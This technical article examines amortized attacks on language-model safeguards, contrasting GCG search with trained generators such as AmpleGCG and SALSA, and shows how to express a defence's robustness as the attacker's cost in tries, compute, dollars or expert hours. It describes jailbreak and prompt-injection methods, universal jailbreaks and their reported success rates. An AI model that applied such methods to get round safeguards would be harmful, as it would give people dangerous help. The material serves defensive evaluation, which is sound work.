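# Amortized adversaries: judging whether a defence depends on attacks staying costly

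## What amortized attacks are and why attack cost can serve as protection

In an amortized attack on a machine-learning system, the attacker does the heavy work once, by training a model, called the generator, that outputs candidate attacks. Sampling each further attack from the generator then takes little work. Search attacks, the older kind, run a new optimization or round of trial and error for every input or request. "Amortize" is a bookkeeping term for spreading a cost over time or over many uses, and the cost here is mostly computing time.

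Generators can produce attacks much faster than search can. *SALSA* (2026), a paper on generating attacks against the safeguards of language models, reports that a search method called GCG took an average of 366.85 seconds per request against Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023. An earlier generator took 3.46 seconds, and the paper's own generator took 0.041. At those rates, 10,000 requests would take about six weeks with search, just under ten hours with the earlier generator, and seven minutes with the newer one. These figures exclude the time spent training the generators and trying their output on the target. Still, if a defence was safe mainly because nobody would spend six weeks attacking it, a generator can remove most of that safety. This kind of safety is a cost margin, meaning that the attack is possible but too expensive to be worthwhile.

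### The attacks in question

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. One example is a cat photograph that an image classifier labels a toaster after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to see. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an attacker who can inspect the classifier can compute whether to raise or lower each one. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, which is one reason attacks on language models proved harder to automate.

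Malware evasion applies the idea to files. A detector scores programs as malicious or benign, and the attacker alters a file until the score drops. For example, if a detector mistakenly flagged a harmless calculator program, its author could change the file until it passed, while making sure the calculator still added correctly. Keeping the program working is the hard part. NIST notes that attack methods built for images do not carry over readily to programs or network traffic, because they produce examples that break the rules of the format.

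A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the restrictions on a language model's output. For example, suppose a bookshop tells its chatbot never to give away endings. A customer could jailbreak it by asking for a quiz "for people who have finished the book" and learning from the quiz who the murderer was. The jailbreaks that worry developers involve weapons or malicious code.

Prompt injection is possible because applications put untrusted text in the same prompt as their own instructions. For example, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's Princeton University biography asks chatbots to include the word "cow" in their output. A chatbot that mentions a cow when summarising the page has followed an instruction in text it was only supposed to summarise. SQL injection was a similar weakness in databases, where a visitor's input ran as a command, and engineers found a real fix by separating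 commands from data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix, because a language model has no built-in boundary between commands and data. Without a complete fix, a system is protected, by design or not, partly by the cost of finding a working attack.

### Search, one request at a time

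*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers have since often treated as the standard search attack on language models. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A loss measures how unlikely the target model is to begin its answer by agreeing: $L = -\log p(\text{agreeing opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{string})$. At each step, GCG uses the gradient of this loss to shortlist promising token replacements, runs the model on a random batch of them to measure their actual loss, and keeps the best. After some hundreds of steps, the string tends to look like gibberish. GCG got harmful answers to 99 of 100 test requests from Vicuna-7B and to 56 of 100 from Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small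 open models from 2023. In this basic version, each run produces a string for a single request, so the attacker must repeat the whole search for the next one.

Published attack times vary widely. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, report 122 hours of GCG for 100 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, or over an hour each, while *SALSA* reports six minutes against a larger model. Step counts, hardware and code can all affect these times. Ordinary engineering can therefore weaken a defence that relies on search being slow, even before anyone trains a generator.

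### Amortization in general

The idea of amortization is much wider than attacks. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the term to statistical inference and finds the same method, often under other names, in robot control and reinforcement learning. Let $x$ be a case to solve, $y$ a candidate solution, and $f(y; x)$ a score that is low when $y$ solves $x$ well. For an attack, $x$ is the request or image, $y$ is the string or the change to the pixels, and $f$ is the attacker's loss. There are then two ways to get solutions:

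| Solve each case | Train one function on many solved cases |
|---|---|
| $y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y; x)$, again for every new $x$ | $\min_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \lVert y^\star(x) - \hat{y}_\theta(x) \rVert^2$, once |

The computer looks for the best $y$ on the left, and on the right for the settings $\theta$ of a function $\hat{y}_\theta$ that bring its outputs closest, on average, to the known solutions $y^\star(x)$ for cases drawn from a distribution $p(x)$. After training, a new case takes one evaluation of the function. In Amos's example, which comes from training a model on images of handwritten digits, the learned function handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

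The function can also learn without any solved cases, by minimizing the score itself:

$$\min_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, f(\hat{y}_\theta(x); x)$$

Training a model to match known solutions requires an attacker to first run many searches to find them. Training it to minimize the score avoids those searches, but the attacker must be able to evaluate $f$ throughout training, usually along with its gradient, and training can get stuck in a poor local optimum.

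Amos also warns that matching known solutions can fail when a case has many of them, as attacks on language models do. When Liao and Sun kept every candidate that GCG tried, instead of only the one with the lowest loss, they found on average more than 12,000 distinct working strings for each request they broke on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Averaging these strings together would be meaningless, so their generator learns a probability distribution over strings, an extension that Amos's framework allows, and the attacker samples from it.

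The savings have limits that matter to a defender. According to Amos, a function of this kind works best when solutions change predictably from case to case and the range of cases is not too wide, and guarantees for unfamiliar cases are hard to obtain. A generator can therefore produce attacks with little computation for requests like those in its training, but may not do so for others. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by starting a short search from the generator's output.

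### Three forms of amortized attack

The simplest amortized attack trains a generator on the outputs of search. Liao and Sun ran GCG on 445 harmful requests and kept the strings that worked on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, which covered 318 of the requests. They trained a language model on these pairs of requests and working strings, then tested it on 100 other requests. With 200 samples per request, the generator broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 99 of them in about six minutes total. Running GCG separately on each of the same requests took the 122 hours mentioned above and broke the model on at most 16. The test set was deliberately hard, with 56 requests drawn from those on which the original search had failed. This makes the result more worrying for a defender, because the generator was clearly doing more than replaying stored answers.

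A generator can instead learn directly against a target, or a stand-in for one, without a stock of solved cases. NIST describes the usual arrangement for language models, in which a classifier judges whether an answer is harmful and its verdict serves as the reward for training an attacking model. The attacking model needs only the ability to send queries. A recent variant, *RL-ATTACK* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to propose word substitutions against a specialised safety judge. To save money, the attacker does not query the target model during training. The method therefore relies on transfer, meaning that attacks built against the judge must also work on a model that was not used in training.

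In the third form, the attacker searches for one string or pattern of pixels that works across many inputs, then reuses it without needing a generator. NIST calls this a functional attack, one optimized for a set of data instead of for each data point. In Amos's notation, the function is a constant, $\hat{y}_\theta(x) = \theta$. Zou and colleagues optimized a single string over 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98 against Vicuna-7B and 84 against Llama-2-7B-Chat. A string that works for most harmful requests in a domain is called a universal jailbreak. The attacker can reuse it without another search, but a defender who has seen it can block it. Fresh strings are harder to block, which Liao and Sun give as a reason for wanting a generator that outputs hundreds per request.

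### Work factor

Long before machine learning, security engineers were judging protection by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break a system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates this with a four-letter password, which has $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possibilities. An attacker who types one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need up to 53 days of nonstop typing, and the paper allows that the password might be called adequate. A computer that tries a million passwords a second gets through all of them in less than half a second. The effort per guess drops in the same way for a string-search defence when a generator appears.

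A work factor means little if it counts the effort of discovering how the system works, because nobody has to repeat that effort once one person publishes the answer. Cryptographers know this as Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder list the same idea as "open design". For a learned defence, it implies measuring cost against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Researchers have often failed to do this. NIST describes a history of published defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

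Saltzer and Schroeder listed work factor among the principles that apply "only imperfectly" to computer systems, because many protection mechanisms can't be defeated by a systematic attack. To get past them, an intruder has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

Learned defences are imperfect in a different way. A systematic attack exists and anyone can time it, but the timing measures only the effort required by the best method known so far. According to NIST, the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs of the kind that underpin some cryptography, so an easier method could still be found. Attackers may also already be using one. NIST cites a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped,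 masked or blurred images rather than using optimization.

### Breakable and still useful

A defence that can be broken can still be useful. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of work factor to language models and argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than it is worth to the attacker. They compare two imaginary models. One writes a defamatory article at the first request, while the other resists nine attempts and gives in at the tenth. If the attack success rate allows ten tries, it is 100% for both models, although the second takes ten times the effort to break. In their view, a defender should aim to raise the cost of the cheapest attack until realistic attackers give up, and does not need a perfect defence.

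The argument is a good one for attacks that earn a little from each of many successes, because someone who gains a few cents per success will not buy an hour of computing to get it. It is much weaker where a single success does the damage, since an hour of computing is a trivial expense for one dangerous answer. The protection also depends on whichever effective attack needs the least computing. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request for GCG to break half of the test requests, but only about 23 trillion with ready-made prompt templates. A defender who quoted the GCG figure would have overstated the margin roughly seventeenfold, even without considering attacks that use a generator.

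A trained generator threatens the margin more broadly, because one person's training run can lower the attack cost for everyone who obtains the generator. Whether it does so for a particular system depends on the resources needed to build the generator, whether its output works on that system, and for how long. These factors matter only if the defence relied on attack cost in the first place, so the person judging it needs to establish early whether it stops attacks or only makes each one costly.

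## Write the defence's claim as a cost to the attacker

To find out whether a "robust" defence stops attacks or only makes them costly, a developer can rewrite its claim in this form: "An attacker of [type] must spend at least [amount] to achieve [goal]." If the amount is finite, the defence has a cost margin, which a cheaper attack can shrink.

The bookshop that doesn't want its chatbot to reveal endings might write: "A customer who has only the chat window must send at least 200 messages to learn one ending." Changing any part changes the claim. A customer with a copy of the same model at home can practise in private and then send a single message. Another might need only the same 200 messages to find a wording that reveals the ending of every book. If the shop sells a new novel that the model has never seen, no number of messages will reveal the ending, so that protection doesn't depend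 on how many messages an attack takes.

The words "at least" are the hardest part of the claim to justify, because a successful attack shows only that the cost is no more than the attacker spent. Testers can report only the lowest cost among the attacks they tried, so careful testers name those attacks in the claim.

The claim also includes a unit. Researchers measure an attacker's effort in tries, computation, dollars or hours of expert work, and a defence can look strong by one measure and weak by another.

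### Tries

Most papers on jailbreaks report the attack success rate within a fixed number of tries. Tries are easy to count, and they matter in attacks on a hosted service because the operator sees each one. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) argues that every extra call to the target gives its operator another chance to notice the attack and step in, whereas computation on the attacker's own machines gives none. The paper does not test how well operators use those chances.

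The testing company Gray Swan maintains the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, for 54 models. In its November 2026 results for requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average against Astra and 18 against Neon. But some attacks work more often than average, and an attacker who finds one will reuse it, so these numbers probably overstate how many attempts an informed attacker needs.

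A count of tries also doesn't measure the work behind each one. A prompt copied from a forum, a string that took an hour of GCG to find, and a sample from a trained generator each count as one try, however much work went into training the generator.

### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens, so the cost of an attack depends on which models it runs, how often, and on how much text. In their setup, one step of GCG tests 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient, which together cost about as much as 131 passes over the prompt. A step of the template attack wraps the request in a ready-made framing and needs only one answer from the target. (Both also pay for a judge model that decides whether the answer is harmful.)

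They then draw a risk-compute curve for each attack. Suppose that the attack gets at most $\lambda$ steps per request and stops at its first success. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests it breaks and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ the average number of operations it spends per request. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 traces out the curve, with computation along the bottom and risk up the side. The main summary figure is the computation at which the risk first reaches 50%:

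$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda} \{\, \bar{C}(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \geq 0.5 \,\}$$

If an attack breaks fewer than half of the requests in ten steps, $C_{50}$ is infinite. The table gives the results, in trillions of operations, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt using the target's reply.

| Parameters in the target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
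|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the cost of GCG rises 20-fold and the cost of templates rises 2.8-fold. Most of the GCG increase comes from running a bigger model, because the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest and the cost of a GCG step grows nearly in proportion to model size.

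The "cost floor" is the paper's term for the cost of the cheapest attack that works. If a defender's goal is to raise it, the owner of the 7-billion-parameter model should ignore the GCG column and work on the templates, because better defence against GCG will not raise the cost floor while templates still succeed.

The cost floor in this study is too low to deter anyone, though. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran ten steps of GCG on 200 requests in about 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. The template runs took at most an hour, or under 20 seconds per request. Renting a card for three minutes costs cents. A defender can use the gap between the two attacks to decide which one to worry about first, but almost anyone can afford both.

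Safety training does not reliably increase the compute an attack needs either. GCG failed to reach 50% risk on the ordinary Qwen3-4B model within ten steps, but reached it after 189 trillion operations on a version with extra safety training. According to the paper, this is probably because the extra training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's strings. Templates needed slightly more compute on the safety-trained version, 24.5 trillion operations compared with 21.2 trillion. The compute needed on that version also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment near one end and cybercrime near the other, so a single figure for the model would hide this variation.

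In a further test, Ehghaghi and colleagues considered an attacker who cannot inspect the target. They optimized GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model as a surrogate and used them against Qwen3-8B. (Their description of the method names a different, much larger surrogate, so it is uncertain how much computation this saves.) Success rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off at 15%, and more computation on the surrogate did not help. By the 50% measure, the cost of this attack is infinite. But an attacker who would settle for 15% of the requests would need only enough computation to run a very small model, so the claim has to state the success rate it assumes.

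Counting operations has an advantage over timing an attack because the count stays the same on any hardware, while published times for GCG vary widely. A defender can also convert operations into energy or money with a single factor for the hardware or rental contract. The count leaves out skilled labour and the risk of detection, and it doesn't match what people pay to use a hosted model, since providers usually charge by the token. In this study it also leaves out attacks adapted to a particular defence. GCG usually takes hundreds of steps, so an infinite cost here means only that the ten steps used were not enough.

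### Dollars

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, priced jailbreaks for four leading commercial models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

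Running all of these on every harmful request would have cost too much, so they tested in three rounds. A combination first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. Combinations that passed all three rounds counted as universal jailbreaks. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

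| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The averages come from dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. This isn't quite what an attacker would pay, since an attacker may need only one, and many of the finds were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of the first success for an attacker who screens each candidate on 8 requests and runs a full test of 103 on those that pass. (A test of 103 is large enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with conventional error rates.) The estimate is a product of four factors:

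$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left[\, 8 + \bar{s}\,(103 - 8) \,\right] \times \frac{n}{W} \times r$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of one attempt and $\bar{s}$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen, so the bracket is the expected number of attempts per candidate. If about $W$ of the $n$ candidates would pass both tests, the attacker goes through roughly $n/W$ candidates before succeeding. The factor $r \ge 1$ raises the cost when the successes are near-copies of each other.

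By this method, the first universal jailbreak costs between \$102 and \$206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between \$307 and \$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges exclude biology, where the random combinations produced no universal jailbreaks. An attacker who skipped the screen and fully tested every candidate would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

The cost estimate depends heavily on the method. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives \$24 for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the estimate for a first success in that domain is \$206. The models rank the same under both methods, and the ranking is the result FAR.AI endorses.

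The result for Grok 4.5 completes the sentence with three blanks. An attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, uses the model through its paid interface and tries combinations at random must spend about \$100 on average to find a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of the chemical requests. The figure is "about" \$100 rather than "at least" \$100 because a cleverer attacker would pay much less. Of the combinations the expert chose, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones.

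For the two models that held, Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to spend at least \$14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. They use a statistical rule of thumb: if none of $n$ candidates works, then with 95% confidence the expected number of successes in a sample that size is at most about three. The \$14,200 is the expected cost of finding one jailbreak at that limit.

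This bound is weaker than it sounds. It limits how common jailbreaks can be among the random combinations, and so sets a minimum on the average cost of finding one, but a lucky attacker could still succeed early. The bound also depends on how much testing was done. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many combinations and again found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled with no change to the models.

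More importantly, the test left out attacks, such as GCG, that search against the live target and adjust each attempt based on the last. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running such a search for every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective on the most robust targets, where fixed prompts stop making progress. The \$14,200 therefore doesn't cover the methods a determined attacker would try next. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

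The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They cover the fees for using the models but not the work of collecting 67 techniques and writing software to combine them. The cost is higher for an attacker who starts with nothing, until somebody releases a similar toolkit.

Alongside the prices, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art protection, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is useful because a model that fails it lacks defences that other developers already use in their products. But it covers only fixed prompts, so passing shows resistance to one class of attack and gives the developer no figure for the cost of the others.

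### Hours of expert work

Some attacks require invention, which a count of tokens or operations doesn't measure. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the time its expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster repair of jailbreaks. Its testers had still found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined.

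Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the time for a single model ranges from about 5 hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Attack times for the latest models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 40-fold rise therefore applies to one heavily defended kind of request on two particular systems.

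The two times also measure different work. The testers spent the 10 minutes on the first system looking up and applying an attack that was already public, while the 7 hours on the second included inventing a new one. If the new attack became public and the provider did not block it, the next person might need about 10 minutes too.

The time to the first break is a poor guide to the effort needed for the second use. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, so an attacker who spends 7 hours finding one and then uses it on 100 requests has spent about four minutes on each. Anyone who receives a copy spends less. The provider can increase the effort again by detecting and blocking the attack, but how soon that happens depends on its monitoring, which the time to the first break doesn't measure.

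Other measures are meant to cover what happens after the discovery, since a jailbreak that took 7 hours to find could be very easy to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports on a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks much as security teams score the severity of software flaws. The grade would reflect how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy.

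Hours are still worth recording, because expertise is scarce and some attackers cannot buy it. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its testers to develop a comparable attack. But anyone who states a claim in hours has to specify whose hours they are, and whether they include finding the attack or only using it.

### Cost per success

Whatever the unit, an attacker pays for failures as well as successes. Dividing the average spending per request by the success rate takes account of both:

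$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{average spending per request}}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use this measure to evaluate a defence that trains a model to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation before each reply. In one of their tests, an automated attacker had up to ten tries per request against the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Without the defence, it used 3.5 tries per request on average and succeeded on 90.8% of requests. With the defence, it used 8.0 tries and succeeded on 38.3%. The costs per success are

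$$\frac{3.5}{0.908} \approx 3.9 \text{ tries} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8.0}{0.383} \approx 20.9 \text{ tries,}$$

so the defence makes a success about 5.4 times as expensive. The success rate alone fell by a factor of 2.4, which understates the change, because it ignores the extra tries.

For attacks spread over several turns of conversation, Miah and colleagues report that the defence increased the attacker's effort between 3.1-fold and 122-fold, depending on the attack. The 122-fold increase is for an attack that succeeded on 86.7% of requests without the defence and 1.7% with it. The test had only 120 requests, so 1.7% is two successes, and one more would have cut the increase to about 80-fold. The defence had also been trained on examples of that attack. Increases for the two attacks it had not been trained on were 3.1-fold and 6.5-fold, which are better guides to what a new attack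 would face. The paper counts turns for some attacks and whole attempts or rounds of search for others, so its figures can be used to compare defences against the same attack, but not to tell which attack takes the least effort.

Menon and Cheng handle cost differently, by reducing the credit for slow successes. Let $S$ be 1 if the attack succeeds on a request and 0 if it fails, $K$ the number of extra calls to the target after the first, and $N$ the most that the test allows. The score for that request is

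$$\max\left\{0,\; S - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

and the average over all requests is the cost-aware success rate. An immediate success scores 1, and a success on the last permitted call scores 0.8. On three open models, this lowered GCG's success rate by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points and PAIR's by 3.4 to 12.

We can learn little about PAIR's cost from its wider range, which only reflects differences in success rate between the models. PAIR used its whole budget of 20 rounds in these experiments, so every success took the full penalty. On all three models, its score is therefore exactly four-fifths of its plain success rate, the largest reduction the formula permits.

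The penalty is also mild and somewhat arbitrary. In the Llama example, the score could not fall below 72.6% without the defence or 30.6% with it, however many tries the attacker used. And because the formula divides by the budget, a success halfway through a 20-call test gets the same penalty as one halfway through a 250-call test. The score is a reasonable way to rank attacks within one experiment, but it can't fill the middle blank of a claim because it doesn't measure how much an attacker spends.

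Cost per success is a suitable measure only if any success is as good as any other. That is roughly true for someone who sends spam, but not for an attacker who wants the answer to one particular question. In the Llama example, the defence held for ten tries on about 62% of the requests, so for those the test shows only that the cost is more than ten tries. A defender worried about a few dangerous questions should ask for the cost of each, including the ones that nobody broke, and give most weight to the lowest.

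The unit should be whatever the attacker is short of. An attacker has few tries if the provider closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, and little money to spend if each success earns a few cents. A small group with funds but no specialists may be short of expert hours. A defender who doesn't know which attacker to expect can write a claim for each, and will often find that the same defence uses up a lot of one attacker's scarce resource and almost none of another's.

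## Separate the one-time cost from the cost of each further attack

A single figure for cost per success works for search, because the thousandth request takes about as much work as the first. A generator's cost per success falls with use, as the one-time cost is spread over more attacks, so a defender has to estimate the one-time cost and the cost of each further attack separately.

### The accounting

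Let $F$ be the one-time cost, $g$ the cost of drawing one candidate from the generator, $t$ the cost of trying it on the target, $k$ the average number of tries per success, and $n$ the total number of successes. Then

$$\text{average cost per success} = \frac{F}{n} + k(g + t)$$

If search costs $S$ per success, the generator is cheaper once this average drops below $S$, which happens when

$$n > \frac{F}{S - k(g + t)}$$

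The right-hand side is the break-even point. For example, suppose a generator takes 100 hours to build, and each success then takes 20 tries of three minutes each, or one hour. If search takes five hours per success, the generator saves four hours each time and makes up its build time after 25 successes. If each try took 15 minutes, a success would take five hours with either method, and the generator would never make up its build time, however short that was.

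All of these terms are easy to underestimate. $F$ includes the failed searches, the work of checking which strings succeeded, and the training, although an attacker who downloads a finished generator avoids almost all of it. $n$ can't exceed the number of successes the attacker gets before somebody fixes the target. $k$ includes the tries on requests that never succeeded, as in Miah and colleagues' cost per success.

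The cost of a try, $t$, includes the fee for the target's answer and the risk of losing the account. Partly for this reason, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target separately from the attacker's other computation.

$S$ depends on which search the attacker would otherwise run. In Liao and Sun's tests, separate GCG searches took 122 hours, or 7.6 hours per success. One shared search over several requests took six hours, and the strings it produced along the way broke 94 of the 100 test requests, or about four minutes per success. At the test's rate, running separate searches on the 445 requests used to build their generator would take roughly 540 hours. Compared with separate searches, the generator makes up for that time after about 70 successes. Compared with the shared search, it never does on search time alone, but it has a slightly higher success rate and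 supplies fresh strings.

If the training set holds $m$ successful attacks, each found by search at cost $S$, then $F$ is at least $mS$. When tries are cheap compared with search, the formula therefore puts the break-even point at about $m$. As a rule of thumb, an attacker who pays the full one-time cost needs about as many new successes as the training set contains to break even.

The same calculation applies to designing molecules. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a generator with two programs that run a new search from each starting structure, and counts the calls each makes to a resource-intensive scoring step. The generator used about 50,000 calls in training and none afterwards. It had used fewer calls in total than one search program after about 100 structures, and fewer than the other after about 150. Unlike the molecule generator,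 an attacker can't reduce $t$ to zero, because a string has no effect until the attacker sends it to the target.

### What the timings leave out

*SALSA* describes a small network that learns to compress GCG's strings into short lists of numbers and to rebuild the strings from them. To get a new string, the attacker feeds the network random numbers. The network doesn't take the request as input, so the attacker can attach any of its strings to any request. The paper compares the network with GCG and with an improved version of Liao and Sun's generator, trained on far more strings (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *AmpleGCG-Plus*).

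The target here is Llama-2-13b-chat. The last row divides the time by the success rate.

| | GCG | AmpleGCG-Plus | SALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings tried per request | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Time to produce them | 366.85 s | 3.46 s | 0.041 s |
| Requests broken | 22% | 99% | 96% |
| Production time per success | 1,668 s | 3.5 s | 0.043 s |

According to the last row, *SALSA* is about 39,000 times as fast as GCG. But the comparison is uneven, because GCG got one try per request and the generators got 100. With one try, *SALSA* breaks only 5% of requests, so a single GCG string is more than four times as likely to work. GCG would also do better with more tries. When Liao and Sun tried every candidate from each GCG run on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of the 30 requests they broke rose from 20% to 77%.

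Giving attacks unequal numbers of tries can even reverse their ranking. A study by He and colleagues gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target. After five calls on Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, in which a language model refines the prompt, led by 60.5% to 43.5% over an attack that makes random changes to the text. After 100 calls, the random-change attack led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

The bigger omission is the time the target takes to answer, since an attack with a generator can need up to 100 answers per request. Liao and Sun's figure of six minutes for 100 requests seems to leave out this time too. Their generator takes about four seconds to draw 200 strings, so drawing 200 for each of the 100 requests would take up all six minutes, leaving no time for the target's 20,000 answers.

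### Who paid for the searches

The *SALSA* network learned from 1,686 strings, all from a corpus that other researchers had already published. Its makers therefore only had to download the strings and train the network, while someone else had already spent much more resources on the searches that found them.

As an illustration, suppose that the corpus disappeared and an attacker had to run one GCG search for each string, at the 366.85 seconds that *SALSA* measured. The searches would take

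$$1{,}686 \times 366.85 \text{ s} \approx 618{,}500 \text{ s} \approx 172 \text{ hours,}$$

or about a week on one machine. Dividing by the 1,668 seconds that a GCG success takes gives a break-even point of about 370 successes, before counting the cost of tries or training. If only 22% of the searches produced a usable string, they would take 33 days and the break-even point would be 1,686, as the rule of thumb predicts. At the slower rate in Liao and Sun's tests, about 73 minutes per search, one search per string would take 86 days.

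The actual cost was probably lower than any of these estimates. The corpus includes strings from partway through a search, so one search could supply several. The searches also ran on smaller models than the one in the timing test. But the uncertainty about $F$ matters little to a defender if attackers can download the same corpus, because they then don't have to run the searches and can recover the cost of the generator almost immediately.

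An attacker can use the stored strings even without a generator. Against GPT-4o, a commercial model OpenAI released in 2024, 100 strings drawn at random from the corpus broke 32% of requests, and 100 generated by the network broke 45%. With 100 requests in the test, the 13-point gap falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The network probably does add something, since one that only repeated its training strings should do no better than the corpus, but copying strings from the corpus would still give an attacker most of the 45%.

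Transfer lowers the average cost further, because strings found in one set of searches can be used against many targets. The 1,686 strings came from searches against three small open models, none of which was a target in the tests. Three-quarters of the strings came from Google's Gemma-2-2b. Besides the 96% on Llama-2-13b-chat, *SALSA* reports 99% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 100% on the older open models Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b, as well as on three newer open models, the largest of which is the 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3.1. On a second set of requests, which included fraud and manipulation, the rate on Llama-2-13b-chat was 85% or 97%, depending on which model judged the answers.

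In all of those results, the attacker gets up to 100 tries per request. The results show that the strings carry over to other models, but not how many tries an attacker would need on those models.

### Cheap candidates still need tries

Llama-2-13b-chat is the only model for which *SALSA* gives success rates for several numbers of tries. The lower row shows the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries if each try had an independent 5% chance of success, which is $1 - 0.95^K$.

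| Tries per request | 1 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success | 5% | 48% | 73% | 80% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Independent 5% tries | 5% | 54% | 72% | 83% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

The two rows stay close up to about 35 tries, after which the measured rate is lower. This is probably because some requests are harder than others, and the easy ones succeed early, so hard ones make up a growing share of those left. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in earlier jailbreak data. Each request followed the independent-tries formula with its own success rate, while the average over all requests rose more slowly.

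If the success rates of individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, there is a simple approximation for large $N$. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive it as

$$\text{success within } N \text{ tries} \approx 1 - c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

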